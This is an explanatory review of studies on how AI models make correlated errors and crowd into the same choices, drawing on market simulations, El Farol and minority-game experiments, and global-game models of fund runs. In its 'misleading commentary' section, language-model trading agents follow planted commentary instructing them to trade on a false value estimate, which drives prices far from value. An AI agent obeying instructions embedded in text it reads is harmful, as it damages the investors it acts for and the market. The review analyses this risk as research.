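Preference optimization, the cause named in the study's title, is a late stage of training in which developers take pairs of answers to the same question and adjust the model to make the preferred answer more likely. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model from before and after preference optimization.

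| Model | Error correlation before | Error correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton's Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The smaller Tulu model provides the cleanest comparison, because its accuracy hardly changed while its correlation rose by 0.24. The Princeton model's correlation rose more, but that model was close to guessing before preference optimization. Guesses are uncorrelated, so some of the increase probably occurred because the model began to give definite answers. Preference optimization is also not the only source of correlation, since a Llama model with no fine-tuning already had a correlation of 0.36.

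These comparisons show that preference optimization makes copies of a model more alike. But copies differ only through the randomness in how a model picks its words, so their correlation measures how consistently the model repeats itself. A model that always gave the same answer to a given question would correlate perfectly with its copies, however accurate it was. Turning down the randomness from a standard setting to a low one also raised Llama's correlation, from 0.54 to 0.85, while its accuracy stayed at about 70 percent.

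Begin and colleagues do not report the correlation between different companies' models before and after preference optimization, so their results do not show whether this step also makes those models converge. Their claim that markets become more uniform as models become more aligned is therefore well supported only for markets that run on one model.

### Capable models that trade alike

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave each of seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its fundamental value, along with recent price trends, volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they averaged five responses per scenario and fitted a straight line relating its orders to the price gap. They then correlated the residuals, the parts of the orders that the line did not explain, for all 21 pairs of models.

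Pairs of models that scored higher on general benchmarks had more highly correlated residuals. Averaging more models could not reduce the variance below 0.010, about half of a single model's residual variance of 0.021. That implies a correlation of about 0.48, so averaging any number of such models would reduce the variance no more than averaging about two independent ones.

The evidence for the link with capability is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest, because those levels were calculated as if the 21 pairs were separate observations. The pairs come from only seven models, each of which appears in six pairs. If the weakest model traded erratically, that alone would lower six correlations, all in pairs with low average capability. More generally, random variation in a model's orders makes it harder to detect what the model has in common with others, so correlations could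 rise with capability simply because better models answer more consistently.

The residuals are also not necessarily mistakes, because they include every response to trends, volatility and analysts' views. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that some of these responses may have been sensible. For example, two good traders who both read an analyst's report correctly would have correlated residuals.

However, a much larger study of actual errors supports the link. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that pairs of more accurate models more often gave the same wrong answer, even when the models had different developers and designs.

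Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in one share over 100 rounds. Its fundamental value rose from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. Each run combined copies of a single language model with noise traders, who bought and sold at random. All traders saw the same price before their combined orders moved it, so they acted simultaneously in each round. The language-model agents also saw a noisy estimate of the fundamental value.

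When language-model agents had accurate information, the price stayed closer to the fundamental value as they replaced noise traders. In markets made up entirely of these agents, the average gap between price and fundamental value was about $1.33 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and $2.10 for the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini's gap was smaller because it placed larger orders in response to mispricing. Correlated behavior did no visible harm here because the agents' shared view was correct.

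### The misleading commentary

In another set of runs, every agent also received eight pieces of market commentary each round. When the commentary was generic and mixed, the agents still kept the price closer to value than noise traders did. When all eight pieces asserted that the value estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high, the average gap between price and value at full participation was five to seven times as large as in a market with only noise traders. Under generic commentary, every order the agents placed pushed the price towards its true value. Under the misleading commentary, 68 percent of Gemini's orders did so, compared with 54 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 42 percent of Sonnet's.

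However, the misleading commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate. After the value rose to $120, an agent that obeyed would have estimated it at $84 to $96, depending on how it applied the discount, and would have sold at $100. Agents that follow instructions would be expected to make this error. The experiment shows that the agents could be misled by text they all read, which is a real danger if many trading agents use the same news feed. It does not show that similarity between models caused the damage, because very different models that all obeyed the same instruction would also have failed together. No run mixed different models, and none gave agents conflicting false commentary, which might have cancelled out.

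The size of the effect also depends on the simulated market. That market had one asset and no informed trader who ignored the commentary. In a real market, such a trader could profit by buying the underpriced share and, with enough money, would push the price back up. Each condition had only three runs. The market tests also did not vary model capability systematically, so the argument that better models create riskier systems rests mainly on the comparison of 21 pairs.

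### Whether mixing providers helps

Begin and colleagues found a much lower correlation between different models than between copies of one model. Ross and colleagues found that sharing a provider did not significantly predict correlation, and they conclude that using models from more providers does not address the main cause. The two groups made different comparisons, so their findings don't conflict. Ross and colleagues never compared a model with a copy of itself, and even their same-provider pairs were different models, such as Haiku and Sonnet. Begin and colleagues had only one model from each provider, so they could not separate the effect of changing the provider from that of changing the model.

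Ross and colleagues also had little chance of detecting a provider effect. Their benchmark table lists eight models, two from each of four companies, and the panel used seven, so only three pairs of models shared a provider.

Their theory predicts a benefit from mixing model families. It divides the variance of an agent's residual into a part that all agents share, a part shared only within a model family, and a part unique to the agent. Agents from different families don't share the second part, so their residuals are less correlated. If we divide the errors that Begin and colleagues measured in this way, 40 percent of the variance is common to all models, 28 percent is specific to one model, and 32 percent is unique to each agent. Switching from copies of one model to many different models would then lower the floor from 0.68σ² to 0.40σ².

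Studies with more model pairs find that sharing a provider or model family has a modest effect. On one leaderboard that Kim and colleagues analysed, two models from the same company were 6.6 percentage points more likely to agree when both were wrong, after allowing for accuracy and other features. On another, the difference was 2.2 points. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Chen and Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared error correlations directly.

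| Study | More similar pairs | Correlation | Less similar pairs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | Copies of one model | 0.68 | Different models | 0.40 |
| Chen, mixed questions | Different models, same provider | 0.53 | Different providers | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | Different models, same provider | 0.40 | Different providers | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Different models, same family | 0.36 | Different families | 0.26 |

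The rows use different models and tasks, so comparisons are mainly useful within each row. The big drop comes from using agents that are not copies of one another.

A lower correlation does not guarantee fewer shared mistakes, because accuracy matters too. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, then both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

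Suppose two agents each accept 20 percent of false claims. Lowering the correlation between their errors, ρ, from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. But if the less correlated partner accepts 25 percent of false claims, the share rises back to 9.5 percent. In actual data, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairs from different families made slightly fewer shared mistakes than pairs from the same family by one method (8.9 percent against 9.8) and slightly more by another (8.9 against 8.4).

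Errors are still correlated enough across providers to limit any panel. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their average error correlation was 0.39, close to what Begin and colleagues found with smaller models on a different task. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and their majority vote was correct 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model.

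Correlations are much higher in forecasts and stock picks, but only part of that comes from models reasoning alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Two forecasters who correctly give every event a 70 percent chance would then have perfectly correlated errors, because both would be 0.3 too low or 0.7 too high at the same time. That correlation comes from uncertainty about the outcome, which no amount of pooling removes in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, and it would remain even if the models reasoned in entirely different ways.

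Zhang's figure of 0.96, for daily stock calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, has a similar problem. In calm markets, when all three models made a call on the same stock, they all recommended buying 97 percent of the time, and models that make the same call are necessarily right or wrong together. The sample is small and covers large, mostly technology stocks in 2026. Within it, the majority was right 59.9 percent of the time and the average model 60.1 percent, so using models from three companies did not improve accuracy. Their identical orders might also affect the price, which is a separate issue.

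### Similarity that calm markets could hide

Two agents might usually disagree and still fail together in a crisis. Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, suggest that this could happen when agents encode market conditions in similar ways internally but turn them into forecasts differently. They propose to simulate groups of agents that disagree equally in calm conditions but differ in how similar their internal representations are, then subject them to large shocks. The paper reports no experimental results. Its mathematics shows that similar representations lower the maximum possible disagreement between two agents, but their actual disagreement need not fall.

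Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Across pairs of models, the classifiers' errors had an average correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.25 for the models' written answers. This is some evidence that the models' internal workings were about as alike as their answers on ordinary factual claims, but nobody has yet shown whether the same holds for trading agents under stress.

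## How agents crowd into the same choice

Agents that reason alike can hurt one another even when none of them is wrong about the facts. When choices are strategic substitutes, an option becomes less attractive as more agents choose it, so a sensible choice becomes a bad one if everyone reaches it by the same reasoning. Economists and physicists have studied this mainly through the El Farol problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe, and the minority game, a simpler game based on it. Researchers have now had language models play both.

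### The El Farol problem

Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagined 100 people who each decide every week whether to go to the El Farol bar for its Thursday night Irish music. Those who go enjoy the evening if fewer than 60 people turn up and regret going otherwise. They don't consult one another, and they know only how many people came in past weeks.

If all 100 people share a forecast of how many will go to the bar, their response will make it wrong. Everyone goes if the forecast is below 60, and nobody goes if it is above 60. A forecast of 40, for example, brings all 100. A better forecasting method would fail in the same way once everyone used it.

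Any outcome in which exactly 59 people go is an equilibrium, because none of them wants to stay at home and none of the other 41 wants to join them. But people have no way to know which group to be in. If everyone has to use the same strategy, the equilibrium is for each person to go with a probability of about 0.6. Attendance then averages about 60, with a standard deviation of about five, and the bar is too crowded roughly half the time.

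Arthur simulated 100 people who looked for patterns instead of calculating equilibria. Each was given a random handful of forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and acted on whichever of their own rules had been most accurate so far. Average attendance settled at 60. People kept switching rules, but on average about 40 percent of the rules in use predicted a crowded bar. If 70 percent had predicted a crowd for a while, only about 30 people would have come, and more people would have switched to rules that predicted low attendance.

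This only works if people have different rules. With the same rules and the same records, everyone would follow the same forecast, and attendance would be either 0 or 100.

An average attendance of 60 is also weak evidence of coordination. Challet, Marsili and Ottino showed in *Shedding light on El Farol* that simulated people can reach it with no intelligence, as long as their rules send them to the bar about 60 percent of the time. A bar that alternates between 100 visitors and 20 also averages 60. Coordination is better judged by how far attendance swings around the limit, because every empty place is wasted and every extra visitor makes the crowding worse. In some of the simulations, attendance swung further when people adapted to past results than when they went at random.

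### The minority game

*Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (Challet and Zhang, 1997) reduces the bar problem to a game with two equally good options. An odd number of players each pick side A or side B at the same time, and those on the less popular side win. With 101 players, at most 50 can win.

Kets (2007) explains in *The minority game* that with 101 players, any split of 50 to 51 is an equilibrium. A player on the losing side gains nothing by switching, because the switch turns the other side into the majority. Even 11 players can split 5 to 6 in 924 ways, and players who can't communicate have no way to settle on one. The only equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy is for each player to toss a coin.

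Coin tossing is therefore the benchmark. Researchers count each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1, add them up every round, and divide the variance of the total by the number of players. The result, called the volatility, is 1 for coin tossers. A group of 101 coin tossers averages between 46 and 47 winners per round, close to the maximum of 50. If all 101 players always make the same choice, the volatility is 101 and nobody wins.

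Challet and Zhang's players remember which side won the last few rounds. Each holds a few randomly chosen rules, which specify a side for every possible history, and follows the one that would have won most often. Volatility depends on the ratio of possible histories to players. When this ratio is low, the players have too few distinct rules to spread out over, so they crowd onto the same ones and do much worse than coin tossers. At a ratio of about one third, players with two rules each do better than coin tossers, because those following one rule roughly cancel out those following its opposite. For 101 players, that means remembering about five rounds. Players with much longer memories behave almost like coin tossers.

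Kets describes two changes that reduce the crowding. In the first, players choose their best rule less consistently, which lowers volatility when the ratio is low and makes no difference when it is high. The second changes how players score the rules they did not use. They normally credit such a rule for picking the winning side, even if following it would have made that side lose. If they instead allow for the effect of their own choice, the game settles into one of the nearly even splits.

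Challet and Zhang also tried replacing the worst player at regular intervals with a copy of the best one. The group improved over time if they occasionally changed one of the copy's rules. With perfect copies, the population filled up with clones and its choices swung wildly, causing what they call "tremendous waste". Skill did not cause the swings. Players with longer memories beat players with shorter ones, and in groups of 1,001, giving everyone a longer memory reduced the swings.

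Having the best rule can be a disadvantage when others have it too. In one set of simulations, *Competition, efficiency and collective behavior in the "El Farol" bar model* found that players with access to the highest-scoring rules did worse than players without them. Those with the rules made the same choices, while the others chose more or less at random and benefited from the crowding.

### Language models at the bar

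*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested language models on a small version of the El Farol problem. Three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to request a unit of a resource that could serve only one or two of them. An agent gained a point for requesting when there was room or holding back when there was not, and otherwise lost a point. In groups of four with room for two, agents on larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 exceeded the capacity in 72.5 percent of rounds, and agents on smaller models did so in 53.8 percent. If all four agents had decided by coin toss, they would be expected to exceed it in 31.25 percent of rounds.

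Mori and Johnson take this as a sign that more capable agents can be worse for the group, but they acknowledge that their comparison does not isolate the effect of model size. Their 43 runs also varied the agents' assigned personalities and how randomness was added to their choices. In groups of three with room for one, cautious agents exceeded the capacity in 25 percent of rounds and optimistic agents in 89 percent.

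Coin tossing is also a hard benchmark for selfish agents to meet. The scoring rule takes a point from an agent that holds back when there is room, so if the other three toss coins, the fourth does better by always making a request. In the symmetric equilibrium of a single round, each agent makes a request about 65 percent of the time, and the group exceeds the capacity about 57 percent of the time. The smaller models came close to that rate, so only the larger ones did clearly worse than independent, selfish agents would.

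There is little sign that the agents' requests were synchronized. In the groups of three that shared a personality, Mori and Johnson's measure of independence was between 2.88 and 2.98 out of 3. The optimists seem to have overloaded the system mostly by making requests nearly all the time, rather than by synchronizing them.

In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) had twenty GPT-4o agents move around a grid with a bar in the middle. Agents inside the bar learned whether it was comfortable or crowded, and it counted as crowded once 12 agents were there. Over ten runs, attendance tended to settle slightly above 12.

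These agents had an easier task, because they could talk to their neighbors and leave if they found the bar crowded. They were reacting to one another rather than choosing simultaneously. They also had no instruction to avoid crowds, and many seemed to enjoy the company. The result is weak evidence of how well language models can share a limited resource when they have to commit in advance.

### When a better model becomes too common

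In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) varied how many agents in a minority game ran on the better model, which neither of the previous two studies did. They wanted to find out how much a better model helps an agent when many competitors use it too.

Their theory divides the players into ordinary agents and agents on a stronger model, which make up a share f of the group. Suppose recent results lead ordinary agents to lean towards side A, so that each picks A with probability ½ + e and B with probability ½ − e. On average, each ordinary agent adds a net 2e votes to A. A stronger agent detects this lean and picks B with probability q, which adds a net 2q − 1 votes to B. The average net vote for A, per agent, is therefore

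2e(1 − f) − (2q − 1)f.

As long as this is positive, A is the more crowded side and agents that picked B win. It reaches zero at the critical share

f* = 2e ÷ (2e + 2q − 1).

If e is 0.1 and q is 0.8, the critical share is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6), or 0.25. The table uses these values for groups of 100 agents and ignores chance variation. Each agent scores +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and the advantage is the average score of stronger agents minus that of ordinary agents.

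| Stronger agents out of 100 | On side A if they herd | On side B if they herd | Advantage if they herd | Advantage if they share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56 | 44 | +0.80 | +0.80 |
| 20 | 52 | 48 | +0.80 | +0.80 |
| 25 | 50 | 50 | 0 | +0.80 |
| 40 | 44 | 56 | −0.80 | +0.50 |
| 60 | 36 | 64 | −0.80 | +0.33 |

Herding occurs when every stronger agent keeps betting against the ordinary crowd and ignores that the other stronger agents are doing the same. Once these agents exceed the critical share, they become the crowd, and their advantage turns into an equally large loss.

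Sharing means the stronger agents divide themselves between the two sides as well as possible. With 40 stronger agents, 24 of the 60 ordinary agents choose side B, which leaves room for about 26 more before B stops being the less popular side. If 26 stronger agents choose B and the other 14 accept a loss, the stronger agents average +0.3 and the ordinary ones −0.2. None of the 14 could gain by switching, but nothing determines which 14 lose. Chong and colleagues therefore treat sharing as an upper limit on what the stronger agents can earn.

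Beyond the critical share, higher reliability q also no longer increases what the stronger agents can earn by sharing, and it makes their loss larger if they herd.

### Eleven agents and two models

Chong and colleagues tested the theory with 11 agents, some running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The prompt explained the rules but did not identify the other agents' models. In each of 100 rounds, every agent saw which side had won the last three rounds, its own choices and payoffs in those rounds, and its total score. Each agent then wrote up to three sentences of reasoning and picked a side. The researchers discarded the first 50 rounds of each run.

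| Agents on Pro | Pro agents' average score | Flash-Lite agents' average score | Pro's advantage | Predicted if they herd | Predicted if they share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | −0.26 | −0.24 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

(Some advantages differ slightly from the gap between the two scores because of rounding.)

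Scores are negative because fewer than half of the agents can win. Eleven agents choosing by coin toss would average −0.25. An all-Flash-Lite group averaged −0.26, while a group using only the stronger Pro model did worse, averaging −0.40.

The results fit herding much better than sharing. In the mixed groups, Pro agents' choices had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.25 with one another, and Flash-Lite agents' choices had almost none. In the all-Pro group the correlation was 0.16. Among 11 agents, even a correlation this small raises volatility to about 1 + 10 × 0.16, or 2.6 times the level for coin tossers, by the same arithmetic that limits the accuracy of correlated estimates. The measured figure was 2.59.

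The predicted critical share was also close to the measured one. Chong and colleagues estimated e at 0.039 from the group with no Pro agents and q at 0.737 from the groups with one, which gives a critical share of 0.14. The advantage disappeared at a measured share of about 0.13. However, with so few rounds, the prediction could easily have been anywhere between 0.07 and 0.25.

The evidence that a lone Pro agent has an edge is weak, because its advantage of +0.11 has a standard error of 0.13. It is also unclear whether Pro agents were judging which way the others leaned. They could instead have shared an unrelated habit, such as switching sides after a certain sequence of results. Six of 11 agents are a majority, so if they tend to pick the same side, whatever the reason, they will tend to lose. Chong and colleagues calculate that such a habit would give six Pro agents an advantage of −0.28,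 nearly the same as the −0.30 for agents that judge which way the others lean.

A more direct test was also inconclusive. Pro agents chose against the Flash-Lite agents' lean 54 percent of the time, about midway between the 50 percent expected if they ignored the lean and the 60 percent expected if they read it as the theory assumes. The lean was so slight that it was hard to distinguish from no lean.

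The pilot therefore offers some evidence that copies of a predictable model lose when there are many of them, and weaker evidence that a stronger model starts with an advantage. Even the first claim rests on one pair of models, one prompt and one to three runs per setting. Chong and colleagues did not test six copies of a middling model, which would show whether the loss comes from Pro's strength or just from having six agents with the same habits.

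### Why private random numbers did not restore the advantage

Without communicating, an agent can reduce herding by sometimes tossing a coin instead of following its own reasoning. If each stronger agent does this with probability r, its average effect on the vote falls from 2q − 1 to (1 − r)(2q − 1), which raises the critical share.

In the example with e at 0.1 and q at 0.8, if the stronger agents toss a coin half the time, the critical share rises from 0.25 to 0.40. But what they earn while they are rare falls from 0.6 to 0.3 per round, and they still lose once they exceed the new critical share. To keep an advantage, they have to randomize more as they become more common. They need to toss a coin just over half the time when they make up 40 percent of the group, and about 78 percent of the time when they make up 60 percent.

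Chong and colleagues repeated most of their runs with a private random number between 0 and 1 in each agent's prompt, which the agent could use or ignore.

| Agents on Pro | Correlation without the number | Correlation with it | Advantage without the number | Advantage with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.21 | −0.04 | +0.03 |
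| 6 | 0.25 | 0.09 | −0.33 | −0.24 |

The number sharply lowered the correlation in groups with two or six Pro agents, but it did not give Pro a clear advantage anywhere. The smaller loss with six Pro agents comes from a single run.

One likely reason is that the agents used the number too little. The obvious rule is to pick A when the number is below one half and B otherwise. Pro's choices matched this rule 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance, which suggests that it followed the rule in about one choice out of six. With the pilot's estimates of e and q, the formula for large groups implies that two Pro agents would need to randomize about 26 percent of their choices, three about 56 percent, and six about 86 percent. A lone Pro agent has no reason to randomize, since it has no copies to avoid.

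The number also seems to have changed how the agents reasoned. Pro made limited use of it, but its choices became less predictable than that use can explain. Flash-Lite mentioned the number in 88 percent of its explanations, but its choices matched the simple rule only 52 percent of the time. Even so, a group of 11 Flash-Lite agents given the number had a volatility of 0.67, spreading out better than coin tossers would. Because every agent received a number, the experiment can't separate its effect on Pro from its effect on Flash-Lite. Giving it only to the Pro agents would be a cleaner test.

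### Copies that are rewarded for choosing differently

Single-round games with one partner show more directly how poorly copies of a model avoid each other's choices. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 language models and 301 people to answer twelve open-ended questions, such as naming a city or a color. Some only had to give a valid answer, some would earn a reward for matching a partner's answer, and some would earn one for giving a different answer. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

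| Condition | Two people | Two copies of one model | Average over all pairs of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models responded to the incentives, but copies of the same model still gave the same answer 27 percent of the time when they should have differed. The rate ranged from 11 percent for DeepSeek-R1 to 93 percent for Gemma 3 27B. Pairing different models removed most of the problem, which fits the earlier finding that copies make far more similar errors than different models do.

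The models generally understood the task, and their written reasoning in this condition was mostly about choosing something obscure. That strategy makes sense for one agent, but two copies that look for an obscure city may well choose the same one.

Lack of ability does not fully explain the failure either. When Ballestero and colleagues told models to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, two copies of a model picked the same answer 12 percent of the time. When one copy picked from such a list and the other reasoned as before, they matched 4 percent of the time, the same rate as people. Other changes helped less. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, reduced matching but left it above the human level. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy reduced matching by only two percentage points.

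Anthropic saw a similar tendency in a group of agents that could communicate. It asked each agent to create something impressive, and over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that could compile its own code. Nobody had rewarded them for being different, so the result shows how similar their first ideas were, not that they tried to diverge and failed.

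Newer models can do much better with a single partner. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each of 13 models that it was playing a single round against another instance of itself, without communication. They scored results from −1 for the worst joint outcome to +1 for the best, with 0 for the equilibrium benchmark. In games that rewarded different choices, several smaller open-weight models scored below −0.5, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86.

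Reasoning alone can't explain a score that high. If two copies receive identical prompts and choose independently between two options, both are equally likely to pick the first option, so on average they will differ at most half the time, the rate they would get by tossing coins. Something must have distinguished the two copies. Sinishaw and colleagues queried them as Player 1 and Player 2, so the models may have reasoned that Player 1 should take the first option and Player 2 the second. This explanation is uncertain, however, because according to the paper the agents had no player number to break the tie.

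Models did worse in larger groups. Sinishaw and colleagues also ran congestion games, in which four to six agents earned less as more of them used the same resource. With two options, eight of the 11 downloadable models scored below the equilibrium benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B did well, scoring about +0.5, but with three options they too fell slightly below the benchmark. The researchers left GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash out of these games because of the cost. It is therefore unknown whether the strongest models' success with one partner extends to larger groups.

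## How private signals set off runs and speculative attacks

In a run, unlike in crowding, each agent wants to do what the others do, so the payoffs alone do not determine whether everyone stays in a fund or everyone leaves it. Economists often predict the outcome with a global game, a game with strategic complements in which each agent sees the state of the world only through a noisy private signal. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced global games in 1993 for two players and two actions, and showed that even a little private noise can leave just one equilibrium. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin used them in 1998 to explain speculative attacks on currencies, and other economists have since applied them to bank runs and mutual funds.

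### A fund that investors can leave

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, worked out a global game about a mutual fund and then had AI agents play it. Fifty investors hold one share each. Thirty of them are active and decide simultaneously whether to redeem their share or stay, while the other twenty always stay. Redeeming pays 1 immediately. To raise that money in a hurry, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, so the liquidation cost is 0.25. Whatever the fund keeps is later worth 2θ per unit, where θ is the fundamental and can be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. If W other investors redeem, staying pays

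2θ × (50 − 1.25W) ÷ (50 − W).

The fraction is the amount of assets left behind each remaining share.

| Other investors who redeem | Assets left per remaining share | Fundamental needed for staying to pay 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 29 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

If the fundamental is below 0.50, redeeming is better whatever the others do. If it is above 0.76, staying is better even if all the other active investors redeem. Game theorists call these two ranges dominance regions. Between them, if everyone knows the fundamental exactly, there is one equilibrium in which all thirty redeem and another in which all thirty stay.

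### How noise leaves a single cutoff

Suppose instead that each investor sees the fundamental plus its own error of up to 0.05 in either direction. Investors with signals below 0.50 will redeem. An investor with a signal just above 0.50 would stay if it were sure that nobody else would leave, but nearly half of the others probably have signals below 0.50, and it knows they will redeem. It therefore does better by redeeming too.

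Every investor can work this out, so everyone with a signal below about 0.53 redeems. An investor just above 0.53 now faces the same problem, which pushes the bound up to about 0.54, then 0.55, and so on. The same reasoning works downwards from the other dominance region. Investors with signals above 0.76 will stay, which makes it safe to stay with a signal above about 0.71, then 0.66. The two bounds meet near 0.57, so the only equilibrium is a threshold strategy in which investors with lower signals redeem and those with higher signals stay.

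The meeting point can be calculated from the beliefs of a marginal investor, whose signal is exactly at the cutoff. It needs to know how many of the other 29 have lower signals, since those are the ones who will redeem. Its own signal does not reveal whether its error is high or low compared with everyone else's. It is therefore as likely to have the lowest signal of the thirty as the second lowest or the highest, and it should give every number of redemptions from 0 to 29 the same probability, 1/30. Averaged over those thirty cases, the assets left per remaining share come to 0.874. Staying then pays 2θ × 0.874, which equals 1 at

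θ* = 1 ÷ (2 × 0.874) = 0.572.

The amount of noise does not appear in this formula. If the largest error shrinks from 0.05 to 0.0005, investors become almost certain of the fundamental, but the marginal investor remains just as unsure of its rank. (The formula is exact only as the noise vanishes. With errors of up to 0.05, the true cutoff is about 0.003 lower.)

### What the panic costs

When the fundamental is between 0.50 and 0.57, investors run on a fund that would have paid them more if they had all stayed. Anand and colleagues call these redemptions panic, because investors leave for fear that others will. Suppose the fundamental is 0.55 and the signals are accurate enough that all thirty redeem. Each receives 1 instead of 1.10. The fund sells 37.5 of its 50 units to pay them, which leaves each of the twenty passive investors with 0.69 instead of 1.10. In total, the fund's investors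 receive 43.75 instead of 55.

The figure of 0.50 understates the inefficiency because it covers only the active investors. When the passive investors' losses are included, redemptions reduce the total payout whenever the fundamental is above 0.40.

Panic grows with the cost of selling assets. The formula gives a cutoff of 0.513 at a liquidation cost of 0.05, and 0.607 at a cost of 0.35. If the fund could sell at full value, the cutoff would be 0.50 and there would be no panic.

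The marginal agent's belief also gives a simple rule for when to attack a currency peg. In *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (2025), a policymaker abandons a regime when the share of agents attacking it exceeds the fundamental θ, which measures the regime's strength. Suppose an attack costs r and earns 1 if it succeeds. The marginal agent thinks every share of attackers is equally likely, so it expects an attack to succeed with probability 1 − θ. Attacking is worth the cost only if θ is below 1 − r. If r is 0.3, the threshold is 0.7, so a peg with a strength of 0.6 will fall, even though it would survive an attack by half the agents.

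### Sharper signals and shared data

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses a global game to argue that AI will make crises faster and more severe. In its model, as in the fund, the cutoff depends on the payoffs, not on the accuracy of the signals. But accurate signals turn a partial run into an all-or-nothing one.

Suppose the fund's fundamental slips from 0.59 to 0.56. If investors' errors can be as large as 0.05, the share who redeem rises from 32 to 62 percent on average. If errors cannot exceed 0.01, the share jumps from zero to 100 percent. Agents that process information better would therefore give less warning of a run, because none would redeem while the fundamental was still above the cutoff.

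The derivation also requires independent errors, which copies of one AI model may not have. If all thirty investors read the same data and misread it in the same way, each knows that the others have the same signal. The marginal investor then has no reason to think that every number of redemptions is equally likely, and both outcomes are equilibria again. Danielsson and Uthemann expect reliance on common data to have this effect, and Morris and Shin (2007) note in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* that public information such as prices can do the same. Danielsson and Uthemann also find that AI agents' speed raises the cutoff, so that runs start at stronger fundamentals. These results are theoretical, and the size of the effects in real markets is unknown.

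### AI investors in the fund

Anand and colleagues replaced the thirty active investors with two kinds of AI agents. The first used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. A Q-learner keeps an estimate of what each action earns at each level of the fundamental, or of its signal. After each action, it moves that action's estimate a tenth of the way towards what it just earned. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate but sometimes picks at random, less often as training continues. Each of the 25 training runs lasted 500,000 episodes and gave each agent about 100,000 random trials.

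The other agents ran on DeepSeek's R1 model. They had no training in the game, and each chose once after receiving a prompt that explained the payoffs. Each investor was a separate query with the model's randomness set to zero, and the researchers repeated every condition three times. They tested both kinds of agents at 25 values of the fundamental, from 0.40 to 1.

| Condition | Q-learning agents | DeepSeek R1 agents |
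|---|---|---|
| Fundamental known | Switch together at about 0.56 | Split between 0.50 and 0.76 |
| Private signals, errors up to 0.01 | Close to theory | Close to theory |
| Private signals, errors up to 0.05 | Redeem too often | Close to theory |
| Fundamental known, fund may default | Redeem far too often | About the same as without default |

When the fundamental was known, the Q-learners chose the same equilibrium in every run. According to Anand and colleagues, they switched at 0.558, the point where an investor would be indifferent if it believed each of the others was tossing a coin. If 29 investors toss coins, the number who redeem will almost always be between 9 and 20, whereas the marginal investor in a global game considers every number from 0 to 29 equally likely. The results fit either belief, because the switching points for coin tossing (0.558) and the global game (0.572)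 both fall between two consecutive tested values of the fundamental, 0.55 and 0.575.

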